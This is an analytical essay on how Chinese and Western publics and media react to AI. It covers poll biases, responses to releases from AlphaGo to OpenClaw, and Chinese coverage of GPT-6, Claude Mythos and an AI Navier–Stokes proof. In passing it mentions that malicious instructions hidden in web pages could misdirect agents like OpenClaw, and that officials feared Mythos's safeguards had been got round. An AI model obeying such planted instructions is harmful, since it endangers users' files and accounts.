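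The Melbourne survey provides another check, because a general habit of giving high answers should raise the scores for both benefits and risks. In KPMG's report on the survey, Chinese respondents rated the benefits of AI at 3.7 out of 5, the same as Italians and a little below Brazilians. They rated its risks at only 3.1, compared with 3.5 in Australia and 4.0 in France. The team also removed people who rushed through the questionnaire or failed its attention checks.

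Acquiescence may also help explain why Ipsos's figure for China is so much higher than the Melbourne team's. Ipsos asked people whether they agreed with a favourable statement, while the Melbourne team reports the shares who thought the benefits were greater, the risks were greater, or the two were balanced. The Melbourne team's lower figure is probably safer to quote.

### Polls by state media

China's state media also run polls, and these deserve much less confidence. At a media forum in Chongqing in June 2026, the state broadcaster China Media Group presented a report on how AI is affecting life in China. According to the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, it draws on 100,000 questionnaires from more than 150 cities and 300 counties, which would make it far larger than any of the foreign surveys. But the questionnaires span 2006 to 2026, so most may predate ChatGPT. The article gives neither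 the questions nor any results. A large sample doesn't help much if nobody outside can check how the broadcaster chose the respondents or what it asked.

CGTN, the broadcaster's international arm, polls "global netizens", meaning internet users anywhere. For the same forum, CGTN (2026) announced that respondents saw AI becoming more important in the media. In July, China put forward proposals on the international governance of AI at a conference in Shanghai, and a CGTN poll soon followed. CGTN Japanese, in *CGTN世論調査 機械が思考し始めるとき、人類は何に答えるべきか* (2026), reports that 82.6% of respondents wanted more developing countries to help write the rules and 87.5% hoped for international cooperation to make AI inclusive. Both answers closely match the Chinese position. These polls are evidence of the state's message, and because they survey internet users anywhere, they don't describe the Chinese public.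 However, 92.6% were worried about deepfakes and false information, so state media evidently consider some fears about AI acceptable.

China Newsweek, a magazine owned by a state news agency, published a more informative survey of 4,747 people in September 2026. Only 5.2% of respondents worried that AI would replace their core skills, but only 2.1% had never used an AI tool. Since only about half of the population uses generative AI, the magazine had in effect surveyed AI users, and its results show little about what other people think.

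### How much of the gap could disappear?

The main comparisons between China and the United States depend on online panels and on respondents answering honestly, not on state media. The table applies two sets of assumptions to the question of whether AI does more good than harm.

| China's lead over the United States | Ipsos | Melbourne and KPMG |
|---|---|---|
| As reported | 47 points | 34 points |
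| With moderate corrections | 25 to 30 points | 12 to 17 points |
| In the worst case | About 2 points | None |

The moderate corrections lower the Chinese figure by 12 points because graduates are overrepresented, as calculated above, and by another 5 to 10 points for self-censorship. The self-censorship correction is a guess, which assumes that people hide their views on AI less than half as often as Robinson and Tannenberg's respondents hid their views on the regime.

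In the worst case, the panels describe only the half of the population that uses generative AI, and the other half is as sceptical as Americans are. Subtracting 22 points for self-censorship, the top of Robinson and Tannenberg's range, then almost closes the gap. But these assumptions are hard to believe. People would have to be as guarded about chatbots as about the Communist Party, even though they tell the same pollsters that AI makes them nervous. Chinese people who rarely use AI would also have to be far more hostile to it than Edelman found, since only 5% of them gave distrust as a reason for rarely using it.

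Sampling and self-censorship could plausibly account for between a third and two thirds of the reported gap. That would still leave people in China at least 10 points, and perhaps 30, more favourable to AI than Americans. Qian's objection doesn't reduce the remaining gap, because it concerns what people mean by their answers. Pollsters are right to count someone as favourable if they welcome AI but also feel unable to refuse it.

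## What happens in China when a new AI tool becomes available?

Pollsters usually ask about AI in general, whereas new products show how people react, unprompted, to something specific. Five releases between 2016 and 2026 attracted a lot of attention in China: the Go program AlphaGo, the chatbot ChatGPT, DeepSeek's R1 model, the video generator Seedance 2.0 and the agent OpenClaw. People repeatedly discussed what the tools were good for, how China compared with the United States, and the danger of missing out. But the strength of these themes varied by release, and posts about ChatGPT were more negative than the polls might suggest.

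### AlphaGo, 2016

Go is a board game from ancient China in which two players place stones to surround territory. It has too many possible positions for a computer to win by fast calculation alone, the method IBM's Deep Blue largely relied on to beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. AlphaGo, a program from Google's subsidiary DeepMind, learned from records of human games and then by playing against itself. In March 2016 it beat the South Korean Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one in Seoul.

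More than 280 million people in China watched livestreams of the match, according to *CHINA.AI* by the media anthropologist Gabriele de Seta (2020). De Seta quotes the investor Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google China, who wrote that the country "plunged into an artificial intelligence fever" overnight. Lee was mainly describing the effect on the technology industry, so the viewing figure is better evidence of the public's reaction.

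Curran, Sun and Hong analysed 27 Chinese and 30 American newspaper articles about the match. According to *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024), the Chinese articles more often portrayed AlphaGo as non-threatening. The finding describes how newspapers presented AlphaGo, and their readers may not have shared that view.

That week, the state-owned China Daily dismissed the idea that AI will turn on humanity but still expected it to take jobs. In *AlphaGo an AI giant, still not a threat* (2016), the staff writer Zhang Zhouxiang called fears that AI might control or enslave people "unnecessary, at least for the time being", because machines only carry out orders. But Zhang also mentioned the robots on the assembly lines of the electronics maker Foxconn and called workers' worries understandable, though not a reason for China to fall behind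 in research.

The newspaper study covers only about 30 articles from each country, so a gap of less than roughly 25 percentage points could easily be due to chance. American news may also sound more alarmed about everything. In *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) used language models to extract the implied lesson of 12,924 English-language news articles about AI, published since 2022 in North America, China, India and the Middle East. North American articles contained more warnings and fewer lessons about innovation and collaboration. Piper and Pearman attribute most of this difference to the generally negative tone of North American news, not to a special concern about AI. That tone may also have affected American coverage in 2016. However, the Chinese press writes in English mostly for foreigners, so the Chinese articles in their sample were mostly not written for the Chinese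 public.

Curran, Sun and Hong attribute the difference they found to culture and to the two countries' different understandings of Go. South Korea does not fit this explanation easily. Go has a long history there too, but many South Koreans feared AI more after the match, according to news reports cited in *AlphaGo and AI Fears* (Conn, 2016), an article for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI. The beaten champion was South Korean, which may have mattered.

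Chinese players soon treated AlphaGo as an opponent to beat. Ke Jie, the country's best player, wrote on social media that AlphaGo had defeated Lee but "can't defeat me", according to The World of Chinese's *The Alpha and Omega of Go* (2017). Later that month, people at a Beijing forum on the match said that a Chinese team would challenge AlphaGo by the end of the year, Fortune (2016) reported. Other players were more interested in learning from it. Sixth Tone, an English-language news site in Shanghai, describes professionals who found the program's win exciting and adopted the new opening patterns from the match.

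Ke played AlphaGo in May 2017 in the Chinese town of Wuzhen and lost. This time the authorities forbade Chinese websites to broadcast the match, even as text commentary. De Seta thinks they were probably worried that a Chinese player's defeat by an American program would hurt national pride. Some people watched on foreign platforms anyway, or replayed the moves on their own boards. The ban evidently did not cover all reporting, since Fortune (2017) found that local news and social media covered the match widely. In MIT Technology Review's *China’s Go Masters and Researchers Are Optimistic about the Country’s AI Future*, a Go teacher in Wuzhen who coached about 50 preschoolers says, "I'm indifferent to the results now," and adds that the question was how AI could help.

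In the West, the Seoul match made the front page of The New York Times. Conn also reports a British Science Association survey in which 60% feared that AI would take over jobs and 36% that it would destroy humanity. The survey was published in the same week, so the match can't have caused much of this fear. But a study by Fast and Horvitz, described by Brauner and colleagues, found that The New York Times had covered AI more positively than negatively over three decades, although worries about losing control of it had recently grown.

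### ChatGPT, 2022 and 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and the more capable GPT-4 the following March. Chinese users could not easily access either, but they talked about both a great deal. For *Last Week with ChatGPT* (2023), Tian, Tong and colleagues collected 145,219 Weibo posts about ChatGPT, written by about 49,000 users up to 4 May 2023. They found only 25,462 posts in 14 months about Ernie Bot, the rival that Baidu launched in March 2023. Per month, Weibo users posted roughly 16 times as often about ChatGPT as about Ernie Bot.

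The researchers had a language model sort the posts into positive, neutral and negative. They then compared the posts from before GPT-4 with those from after it. Most were neutral, and negative posts outnumbered positive ones:

| Weibo posts about ChatGPT and... | Period | Negative | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI in general | Before GPT-4 | 18.4% | 7.6% |
| Education | Before GPT-4 | 15.0% | 2.3% |
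| Education | After GPT-4 | 12.2% | 4.4% |
| Exams and cheating | Before GPT-4 | 41.9% | 2.1% |
| Exams and cheating | After GPT-4 | 23.7% | 5.9% |

People worried that students would cheat, that children would stop thinking for themselves and that ChatGPT made things up. The positive posts were mostly practical. One parent wrote that using ChatGPT for a month had greatly improved a child's English marks. Posts about homework changed the most, with the positive share rising from 4.7% to 17.9% after GPT-4 came out.

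Tian and colleagues conclude that the better model improved people's opinion of such tools, which is plausible, but part of the change may come from what people were posting about. Posts with the word "cheating" fell from 1,569 before GPT-4 to 138 after it, while posts with the word "examination" fell only from 1,921 to 1,325. If the two words make up the "exams and cheating" category, cheating's share fell from nearly half to less than a tenth. Complaints about cheating are bound to be negative, so the category would have become more positive even if nobody had changed their mind.

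The negative shares need similar care. The researchers searched for words such as "cheating", "homework" and "moral ethics", which will turn up more complaints than a general search. A post can also be negative without being hostile to AI. A teacher who complains about students handing in ChatGPT's essays may be happy to use it to plan lessons. "Neutral" is also a broad category, which includes a post by someone who only wanted to know whether ChatGPT was allowed in an exam.

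Studies disagree about whether the Western reaction was more positive than the Chinese one. Tian and colleagues think that Weibo users were markedly more negative about ChatGPT in education than social media users outside China. However, they base this on a study of X posts by early adopters, who tend to be more enthusiastic than other people. *Understanding Public Perceptions of AI Conversational Agents* (2024) compares American and Chinese social media directly and finds that Chinese users were generally more positive about conversational agents, which are programs people talk to, such as chatbots. Weibo users also wrote more abstractly, often about the industry and its prospects. This study is better evidence of the difference between the two countries because it examines both. Some of the disagreement may arise because talk about a promising industry can sound more cheerful than talk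 about a child's homework.

Coverage of AI in major Western newspapers increased and became more negative after ChatGPT's launch, according to an analysis of headlines by Sanguinetti and Palomo that Brauner and colleagues summarise.

Some people in China responded to ChatGPT by paying for lessons. In Asterisk, Zilan Qian writes that more than 250,000 people bought basic AI crash courses in 2023, "terrified of being rendered obsolete overnight". That is only about one in 4,000 Chinese internet users. Some buyers were surely frightened, but others may have been curious or hoped to make money. People rarely pay to learn about a tool they expect to be useless, so the sales suggest that at least some of the neutral majority on Weibo had relatives or colleagues who took ChatGPT very seriously.

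### DeepSeek's R1, January 2025

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. R1 is a reasoning model, which means it works through a problem in writing before it answers, and it performed about as well as OpenAI's best publicly available reasoning model. Anyone could use it for free in DeepSeek's app or download the model itself. DeepSeek also said it had trained the model R1 was based on for a small fraction of what American companies were thought to spend.

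In the United States, shares in Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI, fell by 17% on 27 January. The company lost nearly $600 billion in market value, then the largest one-day loss for any company in American history. Investors feared that if good models were cheap to make, the industry would need fewer expensive chips. President Trump called DeepSeek's release a wake-up call for American companies. Meanwhile, ordinary Americans made DeepSeek the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store. So the alarm came mostly from investors, politicians and the technology industry, and was about Chinese competition rather than AI escaping human control.

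In China, R1 was above all a source of pride. Feng Ji, whose studio made the hit video game Black Myth: Wukong, wrote on Weibo that DeepSeek might be an achievement important enough to affect the nation's destiny. Feng belongs to the technology elite, but The Star describes a similar feeling among many ordinary people, who see their country's ability to compete with the United States on AI as proof of how far it has come. There is much less evidence of what the wider Chinese public thought of R1 than of what American investors thought, because public opinion has no measure comparable to the share price and nobody has published a count of posts like the one for ChatGPT.

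People used DeepSeek, but by mid-2026 Doubao had far more users. Since DeepSeek is much better known abroad, this suggests that pride alone doesn't keep people using an app.

The rivalry with the United States continued after R1. DeepSeek released a preview of its V4 model in April 2026. According to Chan, a major change was that the model ran partly on chips from the Chinese company Huawei, which made it less dependent on Nvidia. American politicians and AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have accused Chinese start-ups of stealing their technology. China calls the accusations groundless.

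### Seedance 2.0, February 2026

Seedance 2.0, a video generator from ByteDance, turns a user's description of a scene into a short and often very realistic clip. Soon after its release, a clip that seemed to show Brad Pitt and Tom Cruise fighting spread widely online. According to The Star, Hollywood filmmakers and writers said their jobs were fast becoming obsolete. Disney and the Motion Picture Association, which represents the big studios, accused ByteDance of copyright infringement.

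The mood in China was much happier. Shares in short-video companies surged, and the hashtag "Seedance 2.0 has been praised to the skies overseas" became a top trend on social media. The hashtag was about foreigners' opinion of the product rather than its usefulness. People were proud that a Chinese tool had impressed the West, and they didn't seem to mind that it had frightened some Westerners.

Jia Zhangke, one of China's most famous directors, used Seedance to make a short film in which he discusses moviemaking with an AI version of himself. "I'm not worried about technology replacing movies," he wrote on social media, adding that films had coexisted with new technology from the start and that what mattered was how people used it.

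The contrast with Hollywood often centres on this example, but the two sides aren't quite comparable. Jia is an internationally known director whose name sells films, and a generator can't easily replace that. Screenwriters and stunt performers have more to lose, both in Hollywood and in China. A fair comparison would require knowing what video editors, extras and animators in China thought of Seedance. The rise in share prices isn't evidence of their views, because investors can gain from the same savings that put an editor out of work.

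People in China also objected, mostly to specific harms. Feng Ji, who had been enthusiastic about DeepSeek, wrote that intellectual property laws would face "unprecedented challenges". A Chinese feminist group drew attention to tutorials for making sexually explicit deepfakes (realistic fake images of real people), which circulated openly on Chinese social media. The group said it had tried to report the images without success. Its complaint was about AI tools and weak enforcement in general, not only Seedance. Soon after the release, ByteDance said it would temporarily restrict videos featuring real people.

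Some people in both countries worried about copyright and fake images of real people. Feng runs a company that owns valuable characters and stories, and so has the same interest in copyright as Disney. Hollywood also feared that the tool would put whole professions out of work, but that fear is largely missing from the reported Chinese reaction.

### OpenClaw, March 2026

OpenClaw is an agent that the Austrian software developer Peter Steinberger created in 2025. It runs on the user's own computer and can operate other programs to finish multi-step tasks, such as collecting CVs from several websites and sorting them. Setting it up takes some technical skill. In March 2026, crowds gathered in Beijing and Shenzhen to have engineers install it for them.

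Chan describes one of these events, where around 50 people waited outside the headquarters of the mobile internet company Cheetah. Similar scenes went on for days at several events. Qian reports thousands of people queuing outside technology companies, including retirees, office workers and housewives. The two accounts could both be right if there were enough events, but even several thousand people are very few in a country of 1.4 billion. The queues are more remarkable for who was in them than for their length, because retirees and housewives don't usually line up for software designed for programmers.

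Sun Lei, a 41-year-old human resources manager in the Cheetah queue, gave two reasons for coming: a fear of falling behind as technology developed, and the hope that OpenClaw could find and screen CVs on several recruitment sites. Qian thinks the polls fail to separate these two feelings.

Zhao Yikang, a student in Macao, sounded simply pleased with AI. "You just need to act as a commander and tell it what to do," Zhao said. During an internship at an estate agency, Zhao used OpenClaw to make promotional videos and run social media accounts. AI also built a website for Zhao's planned photography business in ten minutes, for less than five yuan (70 cents).

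As installations increased, the authorities issued several warnings about security risks such as data leaks. An agent can be riskier than a chatbot because the user gives it access to files, accounts and passwords, so a mistake or a malicious instruction hidden in a web page can do serious damage. According to Chan, the warnings didn't put many people off. Companies carried on as well, and Tencent built OpenClaw into WeChat. The public was keener on this product than the state was, although the state was objecting to its security and not to agents in general, which the AI+ plan promotes.

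In the West, OpenClaw's many admirers were mostly programmers and other enthusiasts who could install it themselves. Security specialists there raised much the same concerns as the Chinese authorities. The main difference was that interest in China spread further beyond people who work with computers. This fits the Edelman poll, in which far more Americans than Chinese respondents were wary of the growing use of AI. Chinese companies also sent engineers out to install OpenClaw, which may have helped it spread.

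### How well do the themes fit?

| Release | Usefulness | Standing against the United States | Fear of missing out |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | Go players learn new moves | Ke Jie's boast and the planned Chinese challenge | Little sign among the public |
| ChatGPT | Homework, papers and English lessons | Weak, as users discussed it far more than Ernie Bot | More than 250,000 course buyers |
| DeepSeek R1 | A capable free chatbot | Very strong | Little direct evidence |
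| Seedance 2.0 | Jia Zhangke's film | Very strong, as in the hashtag | Little direct evidence |
| OpenClaw | Screening CVs, running accounts | Absent, as the developer is Austrian | Given as a reason in the queue |

Usefulness is the only theme with some support in every case. National pride was strongest when a Chinese company had made the product. But people were also very interested in ChatGPT and OpenClaw, which are foreign, so pride can't be the main source of Chinese interest in AI. Pride seems to add excitement when there is a Chinese success to celebrate.

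The fear of missing out has the weakest direct evidence, which consists of course sales and one manager's comment to a reporter. Qian links the courses and the queues to the last-bus mentality, the fear that anyone who misses the current opportunity will be left out for good. Qian may well be right, but people are unlikely to announce such a fear in a hashtag, and reporters have asked very few of them about it.

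Western reactions don't share a single theme either. People in Hollywood feared losing their jobs, investors feared they had overpaid for Nvidia, and over a third of the British public said in a 2016 poll that AI might destroy humanity. Only the last is a fear of catastrophe, and it wasn't about any particular product. People in China also mostly discussed new products as products. Fears of AI taking control came up in 2016, when China Daily dismissed them, but they played little part in discussion of later releases.

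The type of evidence also differs between releases. For AlphaGo, it is mainly newspaper articles and the views of Go players. For R1 and Seedance, it is mostly share prices, a hashtag and the opinions of famous people. For OpenClaw, it is a few interviews with people who had already decided to use it. ChatGPT is the only release for which researchers collected a large number of posts from ordinary users, and those posts were mostly neutral and more often negative than positive. A similar collection of posts about Seedance might be much less jubilant than the hashtag.

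These five releases are also famous partly because they caused a stir. People can also get angry about AI products, as they did over Doubao's fees, though hardly anyone in that dispute objected to the technology itself.

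## How does news of American frontier models reach Chinese readers?

American frontier models aren't offered in mainland China, so most people there know GPT-6 or Claude only from Chinese technology media, which translate company announcements and posts from X within hours. These outlets cover American advances eagerly, usually as engineering achievements. Some also use the term AGI more freely than foreign descriptions of China suggest.

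### The route to a Chinese phone

Many of these outlets run public accounts on WeChat. ChinaTalk's *The WeChat AI Field Guide* recommends several for AI headlines, including these:

- AI Era (新智元), which Yang Jing founded in 2015, mixes repackaged stories from Western technology media with explanations of new research. It does little reporting of its own.
- QbitAI (量子位) is a media start-up that writes accessibly about AI and popular trends.
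- Synced (机器之心), also from 2015, follows machine-learning research more closely than general technology sites do.

For original reporting, ChinaTalk points readers to other outlets, such as GeekPark and 36Kr.

Articles then spread from WeChat to the big portals. For example, *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (henry, 2026), an article on GPT-6, first appeared on QbitAI. An account named after Alan Turing copied it, and a third account posted that copy on the news portal Sina. Phoenix and Huxiu also carry such articles, and even 3DM, a video-game site, republishes news about unsolved mathematics problems. A reader who sees the same story on four sites may therefore have read only one journalist's work.

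Much of the raw material comes from X, which China blocks. *实测GPT-6* (2026), an article on the GPT-6 launch by 新智元 (AI Era), relies heavily on translated posts by Americans. In one, the investor Matt Shumer describes asking the model to fill a virtual world with AI agents that must cooperate to survive, then going to bed. A day later, Shumer heard voices in the living room at night, feared burglars, and found the agents talking to each other on the computer. Readers of the article see only the posts its editors chose, so they can't look through the replies for anyone who doubts such a story, as people on X can.

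Videos follow a similar route. Bilibili users add Chinese subtitles to foreign interviews and upload them, sometimes only in part.

Translators also leave things out. When 36Kr translated an essay by Zilan Qian about AI companions, it dropped the passages on Chinese and American regulation, on the government's worries about low birth rates, and on a Chinese app that vanished from the American App Store. Qian told ChinaTalk that 36Kr probably made the cuts partly because of political sensitivity and partly because of length. Editors have less reason to cut articles about a new model's test scores.

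### How the outlets win readers

WeChat users see little more than a headline before deciding whether to open an article, which rewards speed and drama. *刚刚，GPT-6 Astra降世！AGI测试干到几乎满分* (李, 2026), roughly "Just now, GPT-6 Astra descends to earth! Nearly full marks in AGI test", was on Phoenix by 6:01 on the morning of the launch, Beijing time. These outlets often open headlines with "just now" and use exclamation marks and large numbers.

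Speed causes mistakes. For example, the same article converts the model's price of $10 per million tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes) to 6.719 billion yuan instead of about 67 yuan.

Loud headlines also appear outside AI news. *Capturing Clicks*, a study of 197,303 WeChat posts by Chinese city governments, found about as much clickbait in their headlines as in those of popular non-government accounts. So an exclamation mark in a headline about GPT-6 is poor evidence that the writer, let alone readers, felt unusually excited.

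Some outlets write for calmer readers. 站长之家, a site for people who run websites, announced the same model under the headline *GPT-6 Astra正式发布 价格约为GPT-5.6 Sol的2.5倍* (2026), which puts its price at about 2.5 times that of its predecessor.

### Claude Mythos, Fable 5 and the American order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave it only to selected organisations, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. On 9 June the company released two versions of a successor. Fable 5 was for general use, with questions that looked dangerous sent to an older model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners. Three days later the US government barred foreigners from using either version.

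In the West, the April announcement produced headlines about danger and ability. An American AI newsletter ran *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, while the trade magazine R&D World ran *Claude Mythos leads 17 of 18 benchmarks Anthropic measured*. In June the headlines were mostly about access, such as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) and Nolan's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (2026). But Axios reminded readers near the top that Anthropic had recently thought no existing safeguards were good enough. The popular-science site IFLScience put that reminder in the headline of *Anthropic Has Publicly Released A Version Of The Mythos AI*.

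Chinese outlets were just as quick. 极客公园's *号称“最强模型”的Mythos正式发布，但Anthropic还给它装了个“护栏”* (2026), published by GeekPark, appeared less than two hours after Nolan's article. Its headline says that the supposed "strongest model" is out but that Anthropic has fitted it with a "guardrail". QbitAI led with the model's ability in 量子位's *Claude Mythos 5发布！5000万行代码1天搞定* (2026), whose headline promises "50 million lines of code done in one day". 虎嗅's *Anthropic发布Claude Fable 5和Mythos 5，分层发售面向不同用户* (2026), a WeChat article reposted on Huxiu, led with the business side. It presents the two versions as one product sold in tiers and predicts that other companies will copy the idea.

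So Chinese readers did hear about the danger, though often as a product feature or a sales technique. GeekPark thought the real story was the jump from "too dangerous to release" to "everyone can use it" in two months, and explained at length how the safeguard works. QbitAI was more sarcastic, noting that Anthropic had called for a halt to AI research only days earlier and comparing its chief executive's promotion of the model with Sam Altman's. Two weeks later, *Anthropic完成新版Mythos模型训练，Sonnet 5最快下周上线* (2026), from another WeChat account, 虎嗅, similarly accused Anthropic of shouting for the brakes while keeping its foot on the accelerator.

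The American order covered foreign citizens everywhere, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic could not quickly tell American citizens from foreigners, so it switched both models off for everybody. Officials feared someone had found a way around the safeguards. Anthropic replied that the demonstration it had seen revealed only a few minor flaws, which other public models could also find.

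Mainland headlines mostly stated who had lost access. *美国政府下令：禁止外国主体访问Fable 5和Mythos 5* (2026), from the financial portal 东方财富网, reports that the US government has banned foreign access. *Claude 5被Anthropic停用* (杨, 2026), on the technology site DoNews, reports that Anthropic has disabled the models on government orders. Both articles stay close to the company's statement. National rivalry was more explicit in Hong Kong, where *以国安为由 美国禁外国人使用Anthropic最先进AI* (2026) describes the order as a major escalation of America's AI "containment". Chow's (2026) headline for the English-language South China Morning Post, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*, emphasized security.

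*新AI模型外國不准用！美商務部出手封鎖 Anthropic斷存取權限*, a Taiwanese report from 聯合新聞網, relays an Axios story that also gave security as the reason for the order. An American official told Axios that the government had first tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release.

The restraint of the mainland coverage is a little surprising, since an American ban on foreigners would seem likely to cause anger. But Anthropic had never offered people in China what the order took away, and quick news items have little room for comment. Longer articles from the following days might well have been angrier.

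### GPT-6 Astra's FrontierMath score

FrontierMath is a set of original mathematics problems that Epoch AI built to test AI. For its hardest level, Tier 4, professors and postdoctoral researchers each did a few weeks of research and turned the result into a question whose answer a computer can check. The best score was about 5% when Tier 4 came out in July 2025. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026 and solved the only problem that no earlier model had solved.

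QbitAI's headline was "The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!", but the article is much more careful. Henry explains that Astra did not get everything right, and that Epoch considers the test finished because every problem has now been solved by at least one model. The article also reports that an audit had corrected 12 of the original 50 problems and removed seven. It ends by saying that AI has not solved mathematics, since Astra solved only two of 68 problems in a newer test of questions that mathematicians haven't answered.

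More than two weeks earlier, 快科技's *OpenAI强力新模型！GPT-6一天攻破5道至今未解数学难题* (2026) had used that newer test to praise the model. It credits GPT-6 with solving five previously unsolved problems in a day, two in the standard test and three in extra attempts with more computing power. It also ends sceptically, noting that 63 of the 68 problems remain unsolved and that AI is still far from mastering advanced mathematics, despite OpenAI's talk of an "AGI era".

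The closest American counterpart is OpenAI's own publicity. Its *GPT-6 Astra*, also published in simplified Chinese, rounds the score up to 98% and leads with the model's ability, much as the Chinese headlines do. The German games magazine GameStar was more cautious about earlier results from the same model family. Its *OpenAIs neue KI Astra liefert angeblich neue Lösungen für zehn offene Probleme* uses the word "allegedly" in the headline and adds that mathematicians must now check the proofs. These were different results, so the contrast shows little about how the Western press treated the FrontierMath score.

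### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced on 8 September that an internal system had proved that the equations can break down, with a fluid's speed becoming infinite in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for each of seven problems, including this one. About 10,000 AI agents had worked on it for 88 hours.

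A dispute over credit began immediately. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had been working on closely related problems with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, partly using OpenAI's tools. Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI could have seen their unpublished material. OpenAI denied using customers' data.

Western headlines gave the quarrel a lot of room:

- Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026)
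- Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*
- Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*, which continues with "It Ignited a Controversy Over Who Gets Credit"
- Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, with the controversy in the line below
- Metz, in *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*, a New York Times report that notes below the headline that "not everyone is celebrating"

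Chinese headlines left it out:

- 爱范儿's *OpenAI宣布攻克千禧年难题，清华姚班传奇陈立杰：不可思议的时代* (2026), from the technology site ifanr, adds a comment on an "incredible era" by Chen Lijie, a "legend" of an elite computing class at Tsinghua University
- 快科技's *OpenAI耗时88小时攻克千禧年难题 成本达数百万美元* (2026) stresses the 88 hours and a cost of millions of dollars
- 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 宣布用 AI 模型 88 小时攻克了千禧年大奖难题*, also mentions the 88 hours
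- 王 (2026), in *OpenAI称破解数学“千禧年难题”*, for the newspaper China Science Daily, says only that OpenAI claims to have cracked the problem

Three of the five Western headlines mention the controversy, and none of the four Chinese ones do. With so few headlines, a split this lopsided would occur by chance about one time in eight even if editors on both sides were equally likely to mention it.

The articles differ less than their headlines. Ifanr devotes much of its article to the quarrel, including Buckmaster's emails and OpenAI's denial. China Science Daily quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who was tired of people announcing results through press releases and social media. Readers in either country who went past the headline would have learned about both the proof and the quarrel.

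The Chinese coverage expressed national feeling through individuals. Chen, who works for OpenAI, had not expected AI to solve a Millennium problem until around 2028. Ifanr lists Chen's prizes and degrees, and adds that the Chinese mathematician Wei Dongyi is said to have long studied the same equations. AI Era's article on GPT-6 covers Zhang Yitang's famous 2013 result on prime numbers before the model's improvement on it. Such articles give Chinese readers people to be proud of in an American company's success, and the national feeling in them is gentler than the rivalry that surrounded DeepSeek's R1.

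### Does AGI frame the news?

In *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026), the journalist Derek Thompson interviews Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Sheehan attributes the two countries' different interpretations of the same events to the American focus on AGI. In the United States, he says, "AGI has always been the anchor for how everybody sees AI", so Americans respond to each safety incident or mathematical result by asking whether AGI is close. People in China, he says, judge new evidence "without the conclusion in mind". Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution makes a related point when he calls China "AI-pilled, but not AGI-pilled", a phrase that 凤凰网 passed on to Chinese readers.

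Sheehan's claim is about China's political leadership and doesn't apply well to the technology press. AI Era announced GPT-6 with "AGI has really come!" and told readers that the night would go down in history. Li's "AGI test" is ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that measures how well a model explores and solves tasks in unfamiliar environments. A nearly perfect score on it doesn't amount to AGI, but the headline suggests that it does.

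Chinese outlets largely imported this language. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had welcomed everyone to the "AGI era", and they translated the phrase. Some then expressed doubt about it, as in the article on the five unsolved problems. AI Era writes about AGI mostly with wonder, but also with some worry about work. For example, it asks whether hardware engineers are finished now that GPT-6 can lay out circuit boards.

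The Huxiu article about Anthropic's brakes and accelerator comes closer to the American debate, because it discusses recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. It reports Dario Amodei's estimate that AI has made Anthropic's research 20% to 30% more efficient, and concludes that only the first stage has begun, since people still design the next model. American writers who think AGI is near follow the same evidence, but the article also discusses how the change affects hiring, such as fewer openings for ordinary mid-level programmers.

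Sheehan's "everybody" is also too strong for the American press. The Navier–Stokes headlines were about a prize and a dispute over credit, and R&D World's article on Mythos covered benchmarks and the shortage of computing power.

Specialists also disagree about how seriously Chinese companies take AGI. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics told Thompson that they take it more seriously than most people believe, and pointed out that DeepSeek and its rival Moonshot both name it as their goal. The practical aims of the AI+ plan suggest that Sheehan may still be right about the leadership. But QbitAI's headlines aren't evidence of what officials think, because officials don't write them.

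### Measuring attention

Headlines don't show how many people cared. Search data might help, but the main tools measure different things:

- Google Trends gives a term's share of all Google searches in a place, scaled so that the busiest moment equals 100. China blocks Google, so its Chinese figures describe a small and unusual group.
- Baidu Index tracks how often people look up a term on Baidu, China's best-known search engine, on a scale of its own.
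- WeChat Index combines searches inside WeChat with activity around articles and videos that mention a term. A burst of publishing can therefore raise it even if few readers were curious beforehand.

These numbers can't show that Americans paid more attention to GPT-6 than Chinese people did, because a score of 80 on Google Trends and one of 50,000 on Baidu Index have no common unit. Comparing how sharply each index rose above its normal level would be fairer, but choosing the search terms is difficult. Chinese writers often call Mythos by the ordinary word for "myth" (神话), which also appears in searches for Greek gods and for the video game Black Myth: Wukong. Baidu's figures leave out young people who look things up on Xiaohongshu or ask Doubao.

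Search data also don't show why people searched. ChinaTalk cites Chinese search data as a sign of growing AI anxiety, which is reasonable when the search term is "AI anxiety". But a rise in searches for "GPT-6" could come from worried programmers, investors or students looking for a way to use it.

View counts are safer to compare within a single site than across sites. The counters on Yang's two DoNews articles, which seem to show page views, stood at 10,922 for the article on the American order and 5,453 for the one on the Navier–Stokes proof, but the first had been online three months longer. Neither number is comparable with Weibo's view count for the row over Doubao's fees, because that count covers a whole topic on a very large platform. Comparing Weibo's totals for GPT-6 and for Doubao's fees would be a much better test of which mattered more to the Chinese public.

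## Who warns of an AI catastrophe in each country, and whom do they reach?

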